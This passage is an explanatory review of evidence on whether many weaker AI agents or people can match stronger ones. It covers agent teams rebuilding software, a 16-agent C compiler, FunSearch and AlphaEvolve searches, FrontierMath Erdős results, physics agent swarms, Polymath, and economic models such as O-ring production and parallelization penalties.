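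Sol subagents added an average of 8.8 points on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks. Looking for the cause, Lyu and colleagues found that the single agent often stopped as soon as its own checks passed, even though many hidden tests still failed. When it rebuilt a database tool called skeema, for example, its tests never connected to a database. The researchers then added one sentence telling the single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code, and to check every behaviour it had recorded before finishing. This sentence added an average of 6.7 points and raised the cost by 50%, while subagents had raised it by 275%. But a few tasks account for much of the gain from the sentence. On the median task, it added 1.3 points and subagents added 4.9.

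On the same tasks, the advantage of subagents over a single agent shrank from 6.0 points with GPT-6 Sol to 2.8 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, because the newer single agent worked longer and scored higher.

Teams got their best result in very long runs. On delta, a tool that displays differences between files, a team finished clearly ahead of a single agent even at equal cost, with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The single GPT-5.6 agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team spread its code over 22. Lyu and colleagues think the division helped, but they did not test that separately. Restarting the single agent with an empty conversation sped it up again, though with GPT-5.6 Sol it still did not catch up with the team. Delta was the only one of three such tasks on which the team won clearly, and there was only one run for each arrangement.

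### A C compiler written by 16 agents

The best-known project of this kind had much better checks. In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing, or about $10 a session, to produce 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust. The compiler can build the Linux 6.9 operating system for three kinds of processor.

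No agent was in charge. Each one chose a task, marked it as taken with a file in the shared code, and merged its changes when it finished. This works only if the agents can tell whether a change is good without asking a person. In *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, a news article about the project, Carlini says the checker must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. Compilers are unusually well suited to this because C has large collections of test programs, and GCC, a compiler that people have improved for decades, shows the right result for any program.

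Parallel work stalled when the agents tried to build Linux. When hundreds of separate tests are failing, each agent can work on a different one. Building Linux is a single job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The extra agents became useful again only after Carlini found a way to divide the job. He used GCC to compile most of the Linux files and the new compiler to compile only the rest, so different agents met different bugs in different files.

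The model's skill mattered as well as the number of agents. In his post, Carlini says earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large test suites. This is one researcher's experience, not a controlled comparison, and he did not compare the team with a single copy or a human engineer on the same budget. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner concluded that AI now automates writing code, which makes design more important.

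### Where merging breaks down

Software tools can detect when two agents have edited the same line, but not whether two changes work together. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a service that reads prices from a database. One agent speeds up the service by having it keep a copy of each price it looks up, and makes the existing update function delete the old copy. Another agent, who cannot see this change, adds a function that updates many prices in the database at once. Both changes work alone and merge without a conflict. But after a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns 100 from its stored copy.

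To measure how often this happens, the researchers collected 417 pairs of changes that people had made to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Agents redid both changes in each pair without seeing each other's work. Only one of 834 runs had a test that passed with each change alone and failed with both together. The researchers also built tasks in which one change deliberately altered a function the other agent had to use, and 105 of 108 runs of these tasks failed.

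Neither figure is the rate for a team at work. The Django changes had already gone through human review, which probably removed most of the clashes, and the other tasks were designed to fail. When Xia and colleagues gave the agent a short message describing the other change, 82% of the runs on the designed tasks succeeded. That message was complete and accurate because the researchers wrote it from a finished change. A real agent would often have to describe work it was still doing.

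Lyu and colleagues saw similar failures in their long runs. In one attempt to rebuild solar, which compiles code for blockchain programs, the main agent added a check that rejected any piece of text followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file has this form, so many valid programs stopped working. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and did not notice the error. Single agents also broke their own code this way, but none of their 38 long runs ended with a program that could not be built, while 2 of the 30 team runs did.

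Dividing a program among agents can also leave necessary work unassigned. In a test on the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. That omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent passed and the team failed.

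A plan made in advance can prevent some of these failures. For *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) wrote software that tells each agent which files it may edit and sets the order in which changes merge. In the main test, one agent changed an invoice amount from dollars to cents while another wrote code that added up invoices. The table shows how often the combined program worked.

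| Model | No coordination | Vague warning | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The warning was only that a teammate might be editing a certain file, whereas the plan specified for the second agent exactly how the amount would change. The comparison mixes the benefits of planning and better information. Even with that information, the weakest model failed two times out of five. Muku also listed by hand which files each job would touch and which parts of the program it relied on. For a new program, someone would have to work that out before the agents start.

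## Searching for new results in mathematics and science

Agents that rebuild a program can compare its output with the original's, but a new theorem has no original. People often say that finding a new theorem depends on insight that extra labour cannot replace. "Insight" can mean a rare idea that others recognize as right once somebody has it, such as an unexpected arrangement of points that a computer can check. Many ordinary attempts can in principle reach such an idea if a checker picks it out. "Insight" can also mean judgment about which question or method is worth trying. No software scores that judgment, and extra attempts help with it much less.

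### A million proposals from a modest model

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used an ordinary model to improve on a result mathematicians had worked on for years. Its best-known test was the cap set problem. A *cap set* is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest such collection. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to *n* = 6, and for *n* = 8 a computer would have to search about 3^1,600 possibilities.

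FunSearch looks for a short program that builds a good cap set, instead of looking for the set itself. It works in a loop:

1. The researchers write a program that adds one list at a time, always taking the list with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. They leave the function that sets the priorities to the model, and start with one that gives every list the same priority.
2. The software picks two earlier versions of that function, favouring those with high scores. It puts them in a prompt, worse one first, followed by the heading of a new version, which the model writes.
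3. An ordinary program runs the new version and scores it by the size of the cap set. It discards versions that crash, take too long or break the rule.
4. The remaining versions join the pool from which later prompts draw.

The pool is split into several groups that develop separately, so that one early favourite does not take over. Every four hours the software empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with the best version from a surviving group.

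The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower one that wrote better programs, and used about a million samples in total. They found that the choice of model made little difference as long as it had been trained on enough code. They describe the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas" that probably made little use of the information it was given about the problem.

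For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, while the largest previously known had 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, it takes 24 runs to have an even chance of at least one success and 104 to have a 95% chance, so a team that stopped after ten runs would probably have missed it. In this direct comparison, many weak attempts beat the best result from experts. The two sides did not have equal resources, though, and there is no common measure for a million model calls and years of occasional human work.

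### Why scoring partial progress helps

FunSearch does better than independent attempts because each proposal can build on earlier ones. Suppose a good program needs five improvements, and a proposal has a one in a thousand chance of containing any particular one. An independent attempt has to include all five at once, which happens one time in 10^15. If each improvement raises the score on its own and later proposals start from the best version so far, about 1,000 proposals are enough for each improvement, or 5,000 in all.

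This kind of search works only if partial progress raises the score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say their method suits problems where solutions can be scored quickly, the score measures how much better a solution is, and one part of a program can be left for the model to write. They exclude theorem proving because a proof checker gives only a yes or a no.

People also did part of the work, including one step that could not have come from the scorer. The researchers were studying how fast the largest cap sets grow as *n* increases. Earlier work had shown that this rate is at least 2.2180, and FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated the digits symmetrically, in four groups of three. They then had FunSearch search only for symmetric solutions, a much smaller space, and the lower bound rose to 2.2202. The true rate could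 still be as high as 2.756.

### What a stronger model adds

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses the same loop but can evolve much larger programs. Google DeepMind (2025) tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which applies the method to grids of zeros and ones, argues that such searches work particularly well for finding complex objects that satisfy exact rules.

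Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, combined a small, fast model that makes many proposals with a stronger one that makes fewer but better ones. They tested what each part of the system contributed by removing one part at a time, both on finding faster ways to multiply matrices and on the touching spheres problem. Results were clearly worse with only the small model, so the stronger model mattered more here than the choice of model had in FunSearch. One likely reason is that the model in FunSearch wrote a few lines of code at a time, while the models in AlphaEvolve proposed changes to whole programs.

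A small model can still get strong results with a good search method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) ran a system similar to AlphaEvolve on the same problems, using Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open 30-billion-parameter model. On one problem, packing 32 circles into a square, it beat AlphaEvolve's published result, but only with the full search method. Repeatedly prompting the same model from the same starting point fell short, as did a simpler form of evolution. This comes close to a test of a weaker model against a stronger one, but Qwen3-Coder-30B is newer than the models behind AlphaEvolve and may not be much weaker at writing code. It was also aiming at a score that AlphaEvolve had already shown to be possible.

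### Open problems that give no partial credit

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof, and a nearly correct proof does not count. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested models on 68 open questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them as the most difficult and interesting of the 652 still open. Each solution would have deserved a paper in a leading journal if a person had produced it.

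The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, whose checker is practically certain to reject a wrong answer. Each model made one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and could start subagents. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

The budgets were not quite equal. Astra's prices were not public at the time, so the software calculated its costs using the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices. That excluded a disproof of one problem that had cost $405.

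They then spent much more on Astra, with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test. Spending about ten times as much raised the number of solved problems from two to five, and one of the three extra solutions was the $405 disproof from the original test. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so retrying didn't help with those, but problems 548 and 571 would probably have stayed unsolved with a single attempt each.

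Another 56 problems received two to five completed attempts each, 172 in all, and every attempt failed. If the average success rate had been 2%, all 172 would have failed only about 3% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. It could still be high enough for thousands of attempts to solve some of these problems.

The additional attempts used only Astra, so nobody has made the same effort with the weaker models. Those models failed all 272 of their attempts (four models with 68 problems each), but this does not show that they cannot solve these problems. With an average success rate of 1%, all 272 attempts would still fail about 6% of the time. At that rate a solution would cost around $30,000, which some institutions would gladly pay for a publishable result. The test therefore compares weaker models with a stronger one on the same small budget, not a large number of weak attempts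 with a few strong ones.

Lean also gives an agent less guidance than FunSearch's scorer. It can confirm that each step of a proof is valid, but not that the step leads towards the theorem, so an agent can prove many true statements without getting any closer to it.

Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some of a model's ability. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model solved an earlier Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and writing that proof in Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could find the right argument but run out of money before it finishes the formal version.

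By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, including at least 12 that Astra had not solved in Epoch AI's tests. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month, which an internal model had produced. A newer model thus appears to have added more solutions than a tenfold increase in spending on Astra did. But Epoch AI's list does not include the number of attempts or the amount of compute OpenAI used, so the new model may also have benefited from far more retries.

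### Swarms of agents in physics

The Erdős agents worked separately on each attempt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, tested agents that could share what they found while searching for a new result in theoretical physics. In some thin materials, electrons can settle into a collective state in which they act as if each carried only a fraction of its charge. The *gap* is the energy needed to disturb that state. It is usually so small that the state survives only near absolute zero, and physicists have looked for decades for ways to enlarge it.

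The agents, copies of Claude Opus 5.5, could adjust up to 756 numbers describing how the electrons are spread through the material. Software then simulated each candidate, rejected those that no longer formed the right state, and calculated how much larger the gap was than in the starting design. Like FunSearch's scorer, the software rewarded partial progress.

Swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents worked for up to 48 hours without a leader. They posted hypotheses, results and refutations on a shared board, and the software supplied every number, so agents could build on one another's results without trusting them. Alongside each swarm, two isolated agents worked with the same tools and quota but no access to the board, for a total of six isolated agents for each of the two starting designs.

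| Arrangement | Gain in gap, design 1 | Tokens (millions) | Gain in gap, design 2 | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six isolated agents | 3.2 times | about 340 | 11.5 times | about 310 |
| 5 agents sharing | 7.1 times | 271 | 16.3 times | 173 |
| 18 agents sharing | 10.6 times | 458 | 15.6 times | 423 |
| 48 agents sharing | 10.8 times | 936 | 16.1 times | 979 |

(The token counts for the isolated agents are six times the average for one agent.) The first two rows are the closest match in tokens. The swarm of five beat the best of six agents working alone on both designs and used fewer tokens. Psychologists rarely find this kind of gain over a nominal group when they study people.

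Larger swarms added much less. On the first design, 48 agents used twice as many tokens as 18 for almost the same result. Both swarms had reached the limits the researchers set on the search, though, so there may have been little left to find. On the second design, five agents did slightly better than 18 or 48.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each swarm with its two isolated agents at equal token use. The swarm of five led by 12.1 to 1.0 on the second design, but only by 3.4 to 3.2 on the first. The swarms of 18 and 48 were behind their isolated agents. On the first design, for example, the 48 agents had reached 1.4 and the better isolated agent 2.4. A big swarm uses many tokens before its members have anything useful to share. The large swarms were ahead only in their final results and when compared by elapsed time, passing their best isolated agents in less than two hours.

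Zhang and colleagues write that the swarm's advantage did not come from a larger token budget, because each of its agents used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. Each agent did use fewer, but the larger swarms used many times as many tokens in total as a single agent. The swarm of five supports their claim better than the others.

The logs show that sharing helped because a large gain required changing two kinds of setting together, and different agents had found the useful settings of each kind. In the 18-agent swarm on the first design, 45% of the simulations changed both kinds together, compared with fewer than 1% for the isolated agents. Several agents contributed to the swarm's best result. One raised the gap by a factor of 1.3, and another reached 2.4 with a rule that six others had helped to explain or test. A third combined settings that six agents had found, reached 2.9, and then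 raised the result to 10.56 by pushing towards the limits of the search.

The agents also wasted some effort. Seven requested the same control experiment, and two proposed the same test 13 seconds apart. One agent wrongly concluded that a type of setting did not help, but withdrew the claim within 23 minutes after another agent found large effects. Zhang and colleagues found no false claim that spread through a swarm.

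The swarms beat human physicists' previous theoretical benchmark by a factor of 7.9 on the first design and 2.1 on the second. But the experiment does not show what mediocre agents can do, because every agent was a copy of a leading model. Each swarm size also ran only once on each design, and the results come from simulations of small systems.

### Polymath

Mathematicians tried open collaboration among people long before this. In January 2009, Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem together in public, which led to the Polymath Project. The first group looked for a new proof of a theorem about many-dimensional noughts and crosses. Roughly, the theorem is that if the board has enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares must complete a line. Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen later counted 27 contributors and about 800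 substantial comments over 37 days, by which time Gowers believed the main problem was solved.

Anyone could join, and one contributor was a schoolteacher, but professional mathematicians supplied most of the key ideas. They included Gowers and Terence Tao, who had both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. As in Kasparov's game against the World, the public invitation mainly brought together a small group of strong contributors.

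A later Polymath project shows more clearly what the group added. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 70 million apart. A Polymath group improved parts of his argument and reduced the figure to 4,680. James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, then found a different method on his own and cut the figure to 600. Tao independently found a similar method. The group built on Maynard's method and reached 246.

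The number was the group's score, as the size of a cap set was for FunSearch, and many people could each lower it a little. The two largest reductions came from individuals with new methods. This was not an experiment, so nobody knows how long the group would have taken to find Maynard's idea on its own. The people who improved the score were also experts, so Polymath is weak evidence of what a crowd of amateurs could do.

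### Finding an idea and knowing what to try

These cases show that automated search can produce some rare ideas. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an earlier Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it. Within days, related techniques solved other important problems. The solution was hard to find, but mathematicians could recognize its value. FunSearch shows that a weak model can sometimes reach such a result when partial progress earns a score. The Erdős test does not settle whether weak models can do it when only a complete proof counts.

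The judgment behind a search is harder to replace. Bloom chose the 68 problems, and DeepMind's researchers chose cap sets, wrote the scorer and spotted the symmetry. In the physics study, the researchers picked the question and explained the existing limit, and then, in discussion with them, an AI model proposed the range of designs to search. (The paper's abstract credits GPT-6 Astra with the proposal, but its methods section credits Claude Opus 5.5.) Adamczewski and Bloom also note that their own benchmark measures how well a model solves problems, not how well it finds them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his work, discovering what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them.

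When attempts are cheap, many copies can partly make up for poor judgment by trying more options. In the first two hours of the physics study, the 18 agents on the first design tried 38 different search strategies, while their two isolated counterparts tried six in total. A laboratory could likewise spend $300 on each of the 652 open Erdős problems, about $196,000 in all, without first guessing which ones were solvable.

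Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues that the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question. He quotes a commentator who points out that after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August 2026, the older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable also reached one of them, a proof that a certain kind of infinite group exists. The older models could apparently have found it earlier, but nobody had asked them in the right way. However, they had an advantage over Astra because whoever asked them already knew that the problem could be solved and which answer was correct.

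Trying everything takes much more work when software cannot score the results. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their research but not published. The solutions are ordinary written proofs, so experts have to grade them by hand. In the second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, two or three for each, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also judged novelty, which proof checkers do not measure.

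Adding agents would increase the demand for expert judgment, because referees would have more proofs to read. If an expert needs an hour to judge each one, a thousand proofs take about six months of full-time work. An AI model could judge them instead, but only if it is better at recognizing good research than at producing it.

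## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases involve different workers, tasks and budgets, so their results cannot be measured on one scale. The table compares them on five questions. Where nobody ran an equal-cost comparison, the last column gives the closest result and the difference in cost.

| Case | Who divided the work? | Could one attempt succeed? | Was a right answer cheap to recognize? | Were errors independent? | What did numbers buy at equal cost? |
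|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | Managers and architects, though some of it had to happen in order | Yes, but a small team might need years | Partly; testing took half of Brooks's schedule | No, the parts depended on one another | 22% to 30% less output per person with each doubling of the team |
| Groups and crowds of people | Mostly nobody; chess volunteers shared out the analysis | Often, on short puzzles | Yes for provable answers, no for chess moves | Partly; chess voters followed the same coaches | Groups beat the best of as many individuals in 26% of conditions |
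| Voting | Nobody | Yes, but the right answer also had to win the vote | No, the vote replaced a checker | No; copies' errors had a correlation above 0.9 on exam questions | One to three points on multiple-choice tests, for 90 times as many answers |
| Repeated attempts | Nobody | Rarely, and on some problems never | Yes, where software tests or a proof checker existed | Runs were separate, but hard problems defeated nearly all of them | Five cheap attempts fixed more software issues than one by a stronger model, for under a third of the price |
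| Million-step puzzle | People, who wrote the rule for every move | Almost never for the whole puzzle, 99.8% for one move | No; copies voted, and software rejected malformed answers | Nearly, after the rejections | A perfect run, for more than three million calls |
| Agent teams on mixed tasks | Usually a lead agent | Yes, 32% to 63% of the time | Rarely; the lead had to judge the reports | No, the workers relied on shared messages | Almost nothing on average, even with extra compute |
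| Large program builds | A lead agent, or the workers themselves | Only in part | Partly, by comparing outputs with the original's | No, some parts worked alone and failed together | Usually no more than one agent that worked longer |
| Searches for new results | People set the problem and the scorer; some agents shared out the search | Rarely | Yes, with a scorer or a proof checker | Unclear on the hardest problems | Five agents sharing results beat the best of six isolated ones, with fewer tokens |

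Weaker agents matched or beat something stronger in four of these experiments. FunSearch improved on mathematicians' cap sets, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed more software issues than GPT-4o, MAKER finished a puzzle that stronger models could not finish alone, and a trained team of small search agents beat much larger models working alone. In each, a single agent already had some chance of succeeding at its piece of the work. Each also relied on a checker or plan that the agents did not supply and that contained some of the skill they lacked. Programmers had written the software tests, researchers had written FunSearch's scorer and the puzzle's strategy, and a stronger model with the answers had graded the search agents' reports during training.

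These experiments are not very representative of work in general. Researchers who want to grade thousands of attempts have to pick tasks that a computer can grade, so the evidence comes disproportionately from conditions that suit large numbers of agents.

### When one bad step spoils the product

Economists have a well-known argument that numbers cannot replace skill. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a series of tasks in which a mistake at any one can ruin the result. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If the worker at step *i* preserves on average a share *q*ᵢ of the product's value, expected output is proportional to

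$$q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_n.$$

If a product needs ten steps to go right, workers who are 95% reliable at each step finish it 60% of the time, and workers who are 75% reliable finish it 6% of the time. The better workers are only 1.27 times as reliable at each step, but they finish more than ten times as many products.

Kremer assumed, but did not show, that several weak workers cannot replace a strong one, giving copywriters, chefs and quarterbacks as examples. He then worked out what would follow for wages and trade. He found that the consequences fit known facts, such as secretaries at investment banks earning more than those at retail banks, but he noted that each of those facts could have other causes.

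For AI agents, whether the assumption holds depends on what happens after a mistake. The table shows how many steps it takes on average to finish one ten-step product if a checker catches every mistake without adding any work.

| What happens after a mistake | Workers at 95% | Workers at 75% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices until the end, and the work starts again | 16.7 | 177.6 | 10.6 |
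| Someone notices at once, but the product is lost | 13.4 | 67.0 | 5.0 |
| Someone notices at once, and the worker redoes that step | 10.5 | 13.3 | 1.27 |

When each step is checked and can be redone, the tenfold gap shrinks to the gap at a single step. The weaker workers then need only 27% more labour, however long the chain is. They use less labour than the better workers use without checks, as long as each check takes less than a quarter of the labour of a step.

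The middle row matches a variant Kremer considered, in which workers notice mistakes as they go but cannot repair the spoiled item. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where the master painted the face and hands only if an assistant's figure was acceptable. Here the most skilled workers take the last stages, because mistakes there waste the most work. Samway and colleagues' program builds fit this loosely, since cheap agents helped with early planning but lowered the score when they wrote the code. But an agent that works on files can usually go back to the last good version, so its work is closer to the bottom row.

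That row needs a reliable checker. If the checker accepts every correct step and misses a share *f* of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted step is correct is

$$\frac{q}{q+f(1-q)}.$$

Workers that get each step right 75% of the time match unchecked workers that are right 95% of the time only if the checker misses fewer than about 16% of their mistakes. If it misses half, they get all ten steps right just 21% of the time.

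The failures also have to be random. Kremer's 95% can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one whose products are all worth 5% less than they should be. Retrying helps only the first worker, because the second worker's attempts are all equally poor. A single step that the agents always get wrong stops the whole chain, and a few steps that o4-mini nearly always got wrong kept it from reliably solving Checkers Jumping.

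Kremer mentioned backup workers, such as a second pilot who takes over if the first fails. He hoped that models with a variable number of workers per task might "bridge the gap" between his theory and the ordinary view that quantity makes up for quality. MAKER's voting on each move is a form of this backup.

### Many performances or the best one

The economist Sherwin Rosen made a different argument in 1981 to explain why a few performers earn so much. *Perfectly competitive superstars*, a Minneapolis Fed article, quotes his remark that hearing a series of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". Rosen also pointed out that some technologies allow very few sellers to serve a whole market. *Substitution and superstars* (Perri, 2014) notes that Rosen's model does not require lesser talent to be a poor substitute, because top earners can pull ahead just by producing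 more. The remark about singers is therefore a separate claim that needs its own support.

Many copies of a mediocre agent can match an expert when only the best attempt matters, but not when every attempt counts. The agent must also occasionally produce outstanding work, and there must be a way to recognize it. Most of FunSearch's million proposals were worthless, but the researchers could discard them and lose only compute. On programming contests, the Pythia models were not even occasionally good enough for this to work.

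Rosen's point about technology counts against weak agents, because a company can copy its strongest model as easily as its weakest. Weak copies are therefore worth using only if they are much cheaper or the strong model is unavailable. The retry experiments support this, since the stronger model usually regained much of its lead when it could retry too.

Jones, an economist at George Mason University, modeled an economy with both O-ring and foolproof work. *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, by Collins, explains that low skill in the foolproof sector only makes work less efficient, so a couple of low-skill workers can replace a high-skill one. The usual examples of foolproof work are cleaning and gardening. In the O-ring sector, no number of low-skill workers can replace a high-skill one.

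For agents, the boundary depends partly on their tools. When Lean checks each attempt at a proof, a failed attempt wastes only compute and the agent can try again. This takes theorem proving out of the O-ring sector, even though a flawed proof is worthless. Merging code that several agents wrote stays in the O-ring sector, because the tests may miss a conflict between two changes and the next agent then builds on it.

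### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of how numbers could produce great ability in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks in ways that people in practice cannot. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition of the third form as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many general domains. Current systems include companies and scientific communities, so this is a much higher bar than matching one expert.

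*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that the three forms of superintelligence differ in *direct reach*, meaning the tasks each can do unaided. Collectives do best on work that splits into parallel parts. Bostrom thought all three forms had the same *indirect reach*, because any one of them could eventually build the others. A large group that could not match an expert's judgment might still be able to train a system that could.

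The summary also argues that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, because it doesn't need to split the task or communicate with others, and it finishes a single job sooner. Someone who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. A group may have more varied knowledge, but a fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

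*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that breakthroughs will come from diverse teams of AI agents rather than one superintelligent agent, because a diverse team searches more widely and doesn't settle too early. One of its examples is the cause of stomach ulcers, which most researchers attributed to excess acid for decades while a few dissenters kept the correct bacterial explanation alive. The paper also relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about diverse problem solvers who outperform the best individual ones.

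None of this supports using many copies of one model, which tend to settle on the same answer. The theorem also assumes that every solver can tell whether a new solution is better than the current one, which is the easy, reliable check that success depended on in the cases above. The paper makes a good case for mixing different models, but the scientists in its examples were experts, so it contains little evidence about mixing mediocre models.

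### The penalty for working in parallel

In many models of economic growth, research output per year is proportional to *L*^λ, where *L* is the amount of research labour and λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the output. If λ is lower, output less than doubles because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Forecasters of AI progress call this the *parallelization penalty*.

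| Increase in labour | Output at λ = 0.5 | Output at λ = 0.7 | Output at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 126 times | 1,000 times |
| 100,000 times | 316 times | 3,162 times | 100,000 times |

Making researchers faster doesn't bring the diminishing returns that adding more of them does. If every researcher works 32 times as fast, output is 32 times as high, about the same as employing 1,000 times as many researchers at λ = 0.5.

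Estimates of λ are uncertain. Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI might improve, has used 0.7, and other forecasters have borrowed his value. At 0.7, a company that doubles its research staff gets 1.6 times the output. The open-source projects that Gote and colleagues studied imply a λ of about 0.49 to 0.64, because total output rose by 40% to 56% with each doubling of the team. This range comes from people changing code, so it may not apply to agents making discoveries.

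The history of science could suggest a value near zero. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reported counting significant advances in four published lists and finding that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thought the number of scientists had grown by roughly the same factor, so on his figures total progress did not depend on how many people were working. He blamed organization, arguing that a field has limited attention and can't absorb most of what its members publish. He had not put the data online.

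Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first Nobel-winning experiment was fairly simple, but that within a few years a publishable paper required stacking several flawless layers and placing wires at exact points between them. If discoveries get harder, progress per scientist falls even when no two scientists duplicate work, so the historical decline alone cannot show that λ is low.

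The same difficulty affects newer estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on whether automated AI research could keep accelerating itself, estimates the returns to research on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It uses a number *r*, which combines λ with how fast new ideas get harder to find, and progress compounds if *r* is above 1. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and according to the essay, the data behind them are very imperfect.

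A larger problem with applying *L*^λ to weak agents is that *L* is a single quantity of labour, so someone has to decide what fraction of a researcher each agent counts as. Suppose a laboratory replaces its 1,000 researchers with 100,000 agents, each counted as a tenth of a researcher. Labour rises tenfold, and at λ = 0.5 output rises 3.2 times. But if the agents can't do some essential part of the research, having 100,000 of them doesn't help with that part. The formula applies only if more agents can make up for less skill, even if with diminishing returns.

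### Would many mid-level AI researchers be enough?

AI researchers have argued about this with their own work in mind. In one online exchange, a senior software developer said that managing junior colleagues sometimes took him more effort than doing the job himself. They were competent but did not understand the situation well enough to make good choices, and he found it hard to pass that understanding on. He had never led a team that produced more than about five times his own output, and he couldn't imagine delegating enough to reach ten times. He also worried that a lead who only manages loses the hands-on contact that good judgment depends on.

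The reply accepted his experience but argued that AI agents would differ from junior staff. They might work around the clock at ten times human speed, which would make more of the trouble worthwhile. A company could train one agent for a month and then copy it as many times as it liked. With a vast amount of labour, an organization could also be far more selective, discarding most of the work and having agents study a problem much longer before accepting a result.

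The point about training holds up best, since a copy starts with everything its original has learned. The argument from selectivity depends on how well the judge can recognize the best attempts. If the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand is 3.2 above it. But if the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with real quality, the attempt it picks from a thousand is on average just under one standard deviation above the mean, slightly worse than a perfect judge's pick from four. In that case a laboratory would gain more from a better judge than from another thousand agents. The small model in *Blind Spots* was also a poor judge of its own attempts.

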